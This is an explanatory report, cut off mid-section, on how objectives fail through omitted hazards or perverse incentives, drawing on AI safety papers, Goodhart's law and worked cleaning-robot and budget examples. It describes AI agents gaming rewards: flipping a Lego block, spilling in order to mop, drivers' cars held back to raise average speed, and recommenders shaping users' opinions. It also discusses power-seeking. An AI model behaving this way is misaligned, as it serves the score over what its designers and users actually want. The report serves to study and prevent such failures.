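# Two ways an objective can fail: omitted hazards and perverse incentives

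## What is an objective, and how can it be specified badly?

An objective is the stated goal, score, reward or target that steers a person, a firm or a machine. Examples include a sales quota and the number that a computer program adjusts itself to increase. People write objectives so they can hand over work while keeping some control of the result. That control is imperfect because the work follows the objective as written, which can differ from what its author wanted. The objective may omit a danger that matters, or it may reward someone for causing harm. Engineers, economists and AI researchers have encountered both failures, which need different fixes.

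### Goals, proxies and optimizers

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a large organisation whose leaders want employees to understand some topic better, so they require everyone to attend a training session once a year. Employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it. Better understanding is the intended goal, meaning what the designer wants, including the parts that nobody wrote down, such as that people should pay attention. Attendance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. It is also the whole objective, since nobody checks anything else. The employees and their managers are the optimizer, the general term for whatever searches for high scores on an objective. They count as one simply because they look for the least tiresome way to meet the attendance requirement. Markets and AI systems can also be optimizers.

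The machine case comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function, and it serves as the agent's objective.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to train a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. Stacking is fairly hard, and the agent instead earned its reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards. If the two blocks are the same size, the bottom face is about as high on a flipped block as on a stacked one, so flipping earns about the same reward with less skill. Krakovna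 and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked rather well.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification in a way that covers both cases. Let T(x, y) be how good an output y truly is in situation x, and P(x, y) the proxy reward used in training. Developers cannot observe T, so they build P from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever P does not rank outputs in the same order as T. In the Lego example, stacking the blocks scores well above flipping on T but about the same on P. In the office example, an attentive employee scores higher than a dozing one on T, but both get full marks on P.

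### Why the written objective is shorter than the wish

An intended goal covers every outcome its owner would care about in any circumstance, but a written objective includes only a few features of a few outcomes. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot carrying a mug from one place to another. Its designer wants the mug to arrive within a certain time, without the mug or anything else breaking. The written objective might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula is much longer than "move the mug", but it still leaves out the coffee in the mug, and keeping a distance from objects is only a proxy for not breaking them.

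Part of the gap comes from things the designer never thought of. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, to rule out the flipped Lego block, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss until an agent violates them. Other omissions are unstated assumptions about the world. Someone who writes an objective for directing road traffic may assume, without noticing, that the routing software has no security holes.

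Measurement is another reason objectives are specified badly. A reward has to depend on something a machine or an inspector can register, which is seldom what the designer wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates this difficulty to the principal–agent problem in economics. For example, an employer must set incentives for a worker but sees only some of what the worker does, and pay that depends on the visible actions encourages the worker to concentrate on them.

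For some tasks the gap hardly matters. Rudner and Toner observe that it is relatively easy to describe precisely which tiles of a picture puzzle contain a traffic light, and that machine learning has advanced fastest where good-enough proxies were easy to find. A designer also doesn't always have to write the objective by hand, because a program can learn a reward function from people's judgements of finished work. This helps because judging an outcome is often easier than describing it in advance. But the learned function is also a proxy, since it is based on a limited number of judgements by fallible people.

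### Goodhart's law

A proxy can be a good measure until someone starts optimizing for it. When office training is voluntary, attendance is probably a fair sign of interest in the topic. Once the training is compulsory, everybody attends, so attendance no longer shows who is interested.

This is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The best-known version is more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits this version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin.

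The link between a measure and its goal weakens even when nobody cheats. Suppose that a measure M equals the goal G plus a random error E, where G and E are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Among cases with a score of m, the average value of G is then m/2. On average, half of a high score is lucky error, so selecting for high scores selects for luck as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental form of the effect and hold that it affects every inexact measure. It is fairly benign, since in this model a higher score still means more of the goal on average, though less than the score suggests.

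The outcome can be worse when very large errors are common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression. As the tail grows heavier, the correlation between measure and goal under strong optimization falls towards zero and then turns negative, after which every further gain on the measure sets back the goal. These results concern assumed distributions, and a designer will seldom know what the tail looks like before somebody has pushed the measure to an extreme.

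An objective that worked with one optimizer can fail with a stronger one, even if the objective hasn't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Goodhart effects matter more when more power is directed at optimizing the proxy. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a poor algorithm may never find the odd solution that a very good algorithm finds, and so may end up closer to what the designer wanted.

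### Bad specification and bad learning

A machine can do the wrong thing even when its objective is well written. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classes an objective as wrong if maximising it leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If a system that truly maximised the objective would have behaved well, the designer should look for the fault in the learning.

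*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin, as the designers intended. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end of the level. It had learned to go right, a goal that training never distinguished from getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward.

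A system may fail because it is incompetent or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both faults in one agent. Another team had trained the agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with positive reward for a correct visit and negative reward for a wrong one, alongside an expert companion that already knew the order. The agent learned to copy the companion and did well. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles competently, but it followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward. In another trial, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it could no longer navigate competently and got stuck near the top of the map.

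The competent failure was worse, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned about 0 or 1. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with an internal model of the world. Improving that model should make the system less clumsy, but if the system has learned a biased idea of what is worth pursuing, a better model can make it pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

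It can be hard to tell which fault a system has, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both an imperfect objective and a learned goal that departs from it. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, answered harmful questions because it had learned to be informative in general, not because its training rewarded harmful answers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* treats this as a conjecture, which seems right, since confirming it would require knowing how the reward scored such answers.

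Researchers also define these terms differently. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition the CoinRun designers did specify their task badly, by always leaving the coin in one place. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments that lack a needed constraint, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments specify a task jointly. The narrower definition, in which the objective is the score alone, has a practical advantage because it helps a designer decide whether to rewrite the score or change something else.

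### The cleaning robot

The pairing of these two failures in AI research dates to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They use the example of a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office with ordinary cleaning tools, and they name two broad mechanisms that make it easy to write a wrong objective for such a machine.

One way to specify an objective badly is to reward a task and ignore the rest of the environment. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over to save even a little time, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and the list of things a robot might damage has no obvious end. Amodei and colleagues call such damage a negative side effect.

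An objective can also fail because it has an easy solution that maximises the score but defeats the intent. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. Goodhart's law describes another version of the problem. In an ordinary office, the amount of cleaning done may be proportional to the amount of bleach used, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

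Neither idea was entirely new. Amodei and colleagues cite earlier informal discussion of "low impact" agents and earlier theory about agents that tamper with their own reward. Their contribution was to present the two mechanisms together as separate ways of getting an objective wrong. The robot is a thought experiment, so it shows that either mechanism can occur without the other, but not how often either occurs in real AI systems.

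The categories of side effects and reward hacking need some adjustment to fit water programmes and bounties as well as robots. A side effect is something the robot does, but an objective can also leave out a danger the robot had no part in, such as a gas leak in the office it is cleaning. Reward hacking includes both a robot that closes its eyes, leaving the mess as it was, and a robot that makes new messes to earn reward, but only the second earns its score by producing harm. In this report, an omitted hazard is a danger that the objective leaves out and that would exist whatever the designer chose to score. A perverse incentive is a feature of the objective that makes producing harm a way to score well. Sorting real cases into these two classes takes explicit tests.

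## How do you tell a hazard the objective leaves out from one it creates?

An omitted hazard would exist whatever the designer chose to score, while a perverse incentive means that causing harm raises the score. Each definition gives us a test. The existence test is whether the danger would remain if the objective were withdrawn or replaced. The score test is whether the best achievable score would fall if the harm became impossible and all else stayed the same.

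The tests agree in clear cases. A gas leak in an office is just as dangerous if the cleaning robot there delivers mail instead, and fixing the leak doesn't reduce the robot's cleaning points, so the leak is an omitted hazard. A robot that makes messes in order to clean them would stop if it earned its points by delivering mail, and it would lose points if it had nothing to spill, so its reward contains a perverse incentive.

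"Perverse incentive" is a standard term in economics, but "omitted hazard" is only a descriptive label. Nobody seems to have published the two terms as a pair, although Amodei and colleagues use a similar pair, "side effects" and "reward hacking."

Withdrawing a robot's objective could mean switching the robot off, but a robot that is off breaks nothing, so it is usually more useful to compare it with the same machine doing another job in the same place. In the score test, "best achievable" means the best that a very good optimizer could do, so the test can reveal a perverse incentive that the current staff or software haven't found yet.

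### Three plans for a cleaning robot

Suppose a room has 12 messes and a robot earns one point for each mess it cleans. In plan A, the robot works carefully and cleans 10. In plan B, it hurries and cleans 11, but its arm knocks a vase off a shelf. In plan C, it spills things and mops them up. It cleans 30 messes, 25 that it made and 5 of the original 12, and leaves the other 7. The owner likes plan A best and plan C least.

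The designer considers two fixes. One subtracts 5 points for breaking the vase. The other stops counting messes cleaned and instead subtracts a point for every mess left at the end.

| Plan | Original score | With the vase charge | Scoring messes left | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 10 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| B: hurried, breaks the vase | 11 | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| C: spills and mops | 30 | 30 | −7 | −7 |
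| Winner | C | C | B | A |

The vase penalty moves plan B below plan A but doesn't stop the robot from spilling. Scoring the robot on the messes left makes spilling pointless, but the robot then prefers plan B, because cleaning one extra mess is worth a point and the vase is worth nothing. Plan A ranks first only when the designer makes both changes. The penalty can be smaller than 5 points, but it must be larger than the one point the robot gains by hurrying.

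The score test separates the two faults by making the harm impossible and checking whether the robot's best score under the original rule falls. If the robot cannot spill anything, its best score falls from 30 to 11, so the rule rewards spilling. If the vase is made of rubber, the robot can still hurry without breaking it, and every plan scores the same as before. The rule therefore doesn't reward breaking the vase, which is only a side effect of how the robot earns its points.

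Because the score test requires that "all else stayed the same", it removes the breakage from plan B but keeps the hurrying. Crossing out every plan that includes the harm would remove both. If plan C is already off the list, crossing out plan B lowers the best score from 11 to 10, which makes it look as if breaking the vase earned the extra point, even though the point came from hurrying. Taking care nearly always lowers the score, so this version of the test would misclassify almost every omitted hazard as a perverse incentive.

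### Where the tests disagree

Since each test has two possible answers, there are four combinations. The grid below is an analytical device and not a published taxonomy.

| | Ruling out the harm leaves the best score unchanged | Ruling out the harm lowers the best score |
|---|---|---|
| The danger remains under another objective | A gas leak; a vase knocked off a shelf in passing | A vase stuck in a doorway; power-seeking |
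| The danger goes away with the objective | Lead spread by petrol | Spilling in order to mop |

If a tall vase blocks the only doorway to the next room, the robot can get through only by smashing it. If the vase were unbreakable, the robot couldn't get in and would lose the points for every mess there. Smashing the vase therefore raises the robot's score, as spilling does. But smashing it would also help a robot that delivered mail to the next room, so replacing the objective doesn't remove the danger. The objective leaves out a hazard, and the layout of the building gives the robot an incentive to cause it.

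Power-seeking follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Money, access and freedom from interference help with most tasks, so an agent that could not acquire them would usually score lower. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites arguments that reward-maximising behaviour tends to seek power, but it also cites a result that a reward function can in principle make any desired behaviour optimal, whether or not that behaviour seeks power. An objective could therefore make extra power worthless, but few of the objectives people write do so.

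Leaded petrol is a different kind of mixed case. In the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives it as an example of a design that solved a real problem, by making engines run more smoothly, but did harm that no short laboratory test would have shown. Lead is toxic whatever engineers are trying to achieve, but people were exposed to it in this way only because engineers put it in petrol to make engines run more smoothly. The existence test therefore gives different results for lead's toxicity and for people's exposure to it. The score test gives a clear result, because engines would have run just as well if lead were harmless to people.

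The tests are still useful when they disagree, because the score test predicts whether an optimizer will search for the harm, while the existence test predicts whether changing the objective will remove it. Giving the robot a new task does not protect the vase in the doorway. With petrol, by contrast, nobody was trying to spread lead for its own sake, so an equally good lead-free additive would have removed the reason for using lead.

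The result can also depend on how one describes the harm. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, many US coastal states passed laws that placed unlimited liability on tanker operators. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, the Royal Dutch/Shell group then began hiring independent ships to deliver oil to the US instead of using its own 46 tankers. Oil specialists worried that other reputable shippers would leave too, and that operators with leaky ships and doubtful insurance would take over the trade. If the harm is described as a spill, the oil company gains nothing from it, because hiring ships that never leaked would protect the company just as well. But the company may well profit if the harm is described as the move to worse ships, because ruling out that move could put it back under the liability it was avoiding. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a designer should try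 each before deciding that a harm is unrewarded.

### The fusion generator and the software executive

Two stories in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* come closer than most published examples to setting the two failures side by side.

In one story, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that an amateur could build in a garage. The design works, the user shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the user never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said yes if asked, but nothing prompted it to mention this, and other people will eventually work it out.

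In the other story, an executive worries about the number of errors in the company's software, so developers get a bonus for changes that reduce the rate of error messages on the manager's dashboard and lose money for changes that increase it. The developers stop their programs from reporting problems, and the software fails silently. Customers are no better off at first and probably become worse off over time as more faults go undetected. Wentworth adds that nobody has to hide faults on purpose, because selecting for good-looking figures is enough to hide them.

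The score test clearly separates these two cases. If the generator could not become a bomb, it would still be cheap and produce power, so the request would still be fully met. If software could not fail silently, the developers would have to fix faults to earn their bonuses, and the best achievable bonus would probably fall. The executive's scheme also meets the other half of the definition, since removing the bonus removes the reason to hide errors. The generator is more like lead, in that its physics is dangerous under any objective, but the plans are in circulation because someone wanted cheap power.

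Wentworth uses the stories for a slightly different purpose, to explain why engineers sometimes cannot improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The executive's scheme hides the problem, and the generator's owner doesn't know which problem to look for. These are two ways of failing to notice harm. In these stories they match the distinction between created and omitted hazards, but they don't have to. For example, an office manager may know about a gas leak that the robot's objective omits.

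Readers objected to the generator story when it appeared in an earlier post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. One argued that the story is about misuse. In this reader's view, the AI does nothing wrong, and the world becomes vulnerable because everybody can get a very dangerous technology. The reader pointed out that this could happen even if researchers knew how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and that the remedies would include restricting access to the model.

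The objection is right about who does the final damage and about some of the remedies. But the request still left out a danger that mattered, whether the person who later exploits it is malicious or careless. "Misuse" describes the person who causes the harm, and "omitted hazard" describes the objective, so the same event can be both. Wentworth considers it a design fault to rely on users to ask the right questions.

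Another reader thought the lesson too obvious to be useful, since nothing is guaranteed never to cause harm. That is a fair complaint about the category of omitted hazards on its own. Any objective leaves out countless dangers, most of them remote, so a designer can't tell whether a hazard deserves attention just from knowing that the objective omits it. That depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, which neither test measures.

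A further comment suggests a harder version of the story, in which any easy design for a fusion reactor could be turned into a bomb. Nobody could then remove the danger and keep the generator cheap, so a request for a cheap generator would lead the model towards dangerous designs. By the score test, the danger still adds nothing to the score, because an imagined harmless generator that was equally cheap would score just as well. But no such generator could exist, so the result is of little practical help. If a harm and a high score always come from the same physical property, a designer should expect optimization to produce both.

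### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

AI researchers have a formal tool for questions like the score test. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows that has no loops and in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects. One node is the agent's decision, D, and another is the utility, U, the quantity the agent maximises. The other nodes are facts about the world, and an arrow from one of them into D means that the agent knows that fact when it decides.

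For the cleaning robot under its original reward, the choice of plan affects how much the robot spills, spills affect the number of messes cleaned, and that number determines the score. This gives a path:

decision → spills → messes cleaned → score

The choice of plan also affects the vase, but no arrow leads from the vase to the score:

decision → vase

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a fact X. Informally, the agent has one if its ability to influence X matters to its utility, apart from all the other effects of its decision. In symbols, the condition is that under every optimal policy

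E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for an alternative decision d. Here "pa" stands for what the agent knows when it decides. U on its own is the utility from the agent's actual decision. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value that d would have given it, while everything else followed the actual decision.

The robot's numbers make this easier to follow. Its optimal plan under the original reward is plan C, with a score of 30. Let d be plan A, and carry over only its effect on spills, which is that there aren't any. The robot otherwise behaves as in plan C, cleans 5 of the original messes, and scores 5. Since 5 is not 30, there is an instrumental control incentive on spills. Now let d be plan B, and carry over only the broken vase. The score stays at 30, so there is no such incentive on the vase. (The score test gives 11 instead of 5 for a world without spills, because it allows the robot to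 choose a new plan.)

The diagram is often enough without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that some set of numbers consistent with a diagram would produce an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to the utility through X. If the path is missing, no set of numbers can produce the incentive. They also point out that the definition leaves out side effects. Even if every optimal policy changed X in the same way, there would be no incentive on X if X had no influence on the utility. The vase on the shelf fits this description, but the vase in the doorway does affect the utility, because smashing it lets the robot reach more messes.

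An instrumental control incentive isn't always perverse, however. Once the designer penalizes broken vases, a path runs from the decision through the vase to the score, so the robot has an incentive to control the vase. But the robot now gains by keeping the vase whole. The definition covers both harmful and protective influence without distinguishing them. The score test distinguishes them by removing the harm and checking whether the best score falls.

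The agent must also be able to influence the thing in question. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier definition under which a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when it has no means of doing so. In the paper's own example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. This affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because they can't. Similarly, a robot that earns points for each mess it cleans would benefit from clumsy office workers, but that part of the reward does no harm as long as the robot can't make them clumsier. It could do harm if someone let the robot choose where to put the coffee, because the robot could then make spills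 more likely.

Everitt and colleagues apply their method to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so the diagram has a path from the decision through opinions to reward. The system might, for example, show posts that provoke strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. If that model correctly predicts what the user would click with their original opinions, changing those opinions earns no extra reward. The posts can still change them by accident, so the redesign turns a perverse incentive into an omitted hazard.

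The limits of this method also apply to the informal tests. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is compared with others, that the analyst has to know the causal relationships, and that relationships that change over time are hard to diagram. A missing arrow may mean that an influence doesn't exist or that the person who drew the diagram didn't know about it. Many hazards are left out of objectives because the designer didn't know about them either.

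### Why "hackable" covers both

Skalse and colleagues offer what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It concerns a pair of reward functions, typically the proxy and the true reward. Let J₁ and J₂ be the total reward that a policy can expect to earn under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes things truly worse. It doesn't matter why.

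The cleaning robot's original score ranks the three plans in the reverse of the owner's order, so the reward is hackable. If the designer only adds a penalty for the vase, the reward is still hackable because plan C scores higher than plan A. If the designer only switches to scoring messes left, it is still hackable because plan B scores higher than plan A. Over these three plans, the reward stops being hackable only after both repairs. Applying the definition correctly shows that something is wrong at each stage, but not whether the remaining fault is an omission or an incentive.

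Skalse and colleagues use their own example of a cleaning robot to show how broad the definition is. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values cleaning each room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. The proxy is hackable simply because it leaves out two rooms, even though the robot doesn't damage anything or exploit a loophole. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it isn't hackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

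Even this exception disappears if the robot can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic 90% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen scores them 0.9 and 0, but the owner values them at 0.9 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. When policies can be random, a pair of reward functions is hackable unless both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative. The bigger problem for sorting failures is that it counts almost every imperfect objective as hackable.

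A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is less strict. It judges a proxy against a base policy, an existing way of doing the task, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. This excludes many trivial cases, such as a proxy whose best policy still improves on existing practice, but it doesn't separate the two classes either. If the base policy is careful cleaning, plan A, and both proxies meet the correlation condition, then both are hackable. The original score leads to plan C and the messes-left score leads to plan B, and both plans are worse than plan A.

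### Unintended, unforeseen and perverse

Social scientists were classifying unwelcome consequences long before reinforcement learning existed. In 1692 the philosopher John Locke opposed a bill to cut the maximum rate of interest from 6% to 4%, arguing that it would hurt the borrowers it was meant to help. He predicted that lenders would find ways around the limit at borrowers' expense, and that where people obeyed it there would be less credit. Econlib credits the American sociologist Robert K. Merton with the first full analysis of such effects, in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action.

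Merton identified five sources of unanticipated consequences. The most common are ignorance and error. People may also want a result so much that they choose to ignore its other effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Basic values can undermine themselves, as when a belief in hard work and thrift produces the wealth that weakens it. A public prediction can also change behaviour and so prove false. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) describes these as cognitive limits on people's ability to anticipate consequences correctly.

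Merton's list explains why someone failed to foresee or heed a harm, and several items on it can each lead to either kind of bad objective. Ignorance can lead an engineer to overlook a toxic additive, or an official to offer a bounty on an animal without realizing that people might breed it to collect the money. Someone who badly wants quick results may ignore a known poison or a known loophole.

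Foresight is also separate from intention. Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences in 1936, but in later work he used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing, and "unintended consequences" became the usual phrase. A doctor who prescribes a drug doesn't intend its side effects but often expects them and judges that the benefit is worth it. An omitted hazard can also be foreseen but unintended. It counts as omitted because the objective leaves it out, and the author may have done so through ignorance, to save money or because some other rule was supposed to deal with it. Likewise, a manager can foresee that a sales quota will encourage dishonest selling and introduce the quota anyway.

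Social scientists commonly distinguish unexpected drawbacks from perverse results. Irrigation can bring more water to farms but also spread waterborne diseases such as schistosomiasis, which is a drawback alongside the intended benefit. Irrigation can also leave salt in the soil and eventually reduce the harvests it was supposed to increase. This is a perverse result because it is the opposite of what the planners wanted.

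A policy has a perverse result when it reverses its own purpose, and a perverse incentive when it rewards harm. An irrigation scheme that makes soil salty has a perverse result but no perverse incentive. Even if officials judge it by this year's harvest, the salt doesn't make the scheme look better, because the harvest would be at least as good without the salt. A bonus for factory output, by contrast, might reward workers for dumping waste in a river. That would be a perverse incentive without a perverse result, since output would still go up, as the managers intended.

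### Taxonomies that cut elsewhere

AI researchers have proposed finer classifications of bad objectives for other purposes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards for simulated tasks and sorted them by how they differed from the true reward. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an ontological misspecification uses different measures to capture the same concept. One with a scope misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

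Pan and colleagues' ontological group contains both omitted hazards and perverse incentives. In one simulation, a program sets the level of social distancing during an epidemic. Its proxy includes health and the economy but ignores political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions while there were still few visible signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues describe as politically unfavourable. Political cost is an omitted hazard here because public discontent did not raise the program's score, which would have been the same if everyone had accepted the rules cheerfully.

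In another simulation, a program controls some of the cars joining a busy highway, and its proxy is average speed instead of average commuting time. Larger models stopped their cars before the junction. Average speed rose because the more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars got nowhere. The program would lose that gain in speed if it could not hold cars back, so the proxy rewards the harm and creates a perverse incentive. Both proxies use the wrong measure, which is helpful to know when correcting a formula, but only this one rewards the harm, which is more important when predicting what a more capable optimizer will try.

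Scope errors are also mixed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that measures speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Moving cars off the highway raises the city's score, but the resulting jam on a local street adds nothing to it. As with the oil tankers, the result of the score test depends on whether we count the jam or the diversion as the harm.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by how a proxy diverges from a goal. In the regressional form, selection favors lucky error. In the extremal form, optimization moves the system into conditions where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal form, the person using the measure changes the relationship by acting on it, as when many windmills slow the wind that their builders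 had measured. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

Perverse incentives appear in the adversarial group as "cobra effects", after a doubtful story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's description, an agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant, and changes it to raise the measure. In the cobra story, that cause is the number of snakes in cages. The adversarial group is wider than the class of perverse incentives because it also includes agents who distort a measure without any reward from the regulator.

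Omitted hazards are harder to place. The vase on the shelf fits best in the extremal group. The score ignores the vase, so a plan scores the same whether or not the vase survives. In ordinary cleaning, a high score and an undamaged room may go together, but a robot that maximizes the score has no reason to keep to the plans where they do. The gas leak doesn't fit in any group, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes, and the leak was there before the robot started to clean. Some omitted hazards, like the leak, therefore stay the same however hard anyone pursues the objective, while others, like the danger to the vase, get worse as the robot hurries.

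## Why does pursuing an objective worsen dangers it does not mention?

An objective that leaves out a danger gives an optimizer no reason to prevent it. If carelessness frees time, money or material that would raise the score, a good enough optimizer will be careless. For example, a robot hurrying to earn points endangers a vase because taking care uses time that could earn more points.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes a general statement of this idea by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell's "often" leaves open when this happens and how bad the result is.

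### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when an incomplete objective is sure to end badly. The model represents the world as a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each attribute measures something a person cares about, and the person's true utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises.

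Resources are finite, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises with every attribute. No attribute can fall below its floor, b.

The person can change the world only through a robot. They choose fewer than L of the attributes and give the robot a proxy utility that depends only on those. The robot then moves the world from one possible state to another until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results don't depend on a particular algorithm.

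They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the earlier state couldn't have been final.

This may not be a disaster, because life at the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are affordable and at least as good as u must be compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't go on for ever in any direction. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction must either run out of resources or make things worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility,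 however low, the robot will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its limit without leaving true utility permanently below some level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive account. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

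(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much utility a person gets from spending a little more of the budget on it. Sensitivity usually falls as an attribute grows, either because people care less about each extra unit or because each extra unit uses more of the budget. Shifting resources towards the proxy can therefore raise utility at first and later reduce it.

Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same eventually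 happened with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. The proxy is highest when its two attributes are at about 7.07 and the others are at zero, which gives a true utility of only 14.1.

### Twelve units of staff time

Suppose a town has 12 units of staff time to divide among road repairs (a), buses (b) and boiler inspections (c). Each extra unit spent on a task helps less than the one before, so we can model the true value of a split as √a + √b + √c. The town's performance score leaves out boilers, so it is √a + √b.

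| Split (a, b, c) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

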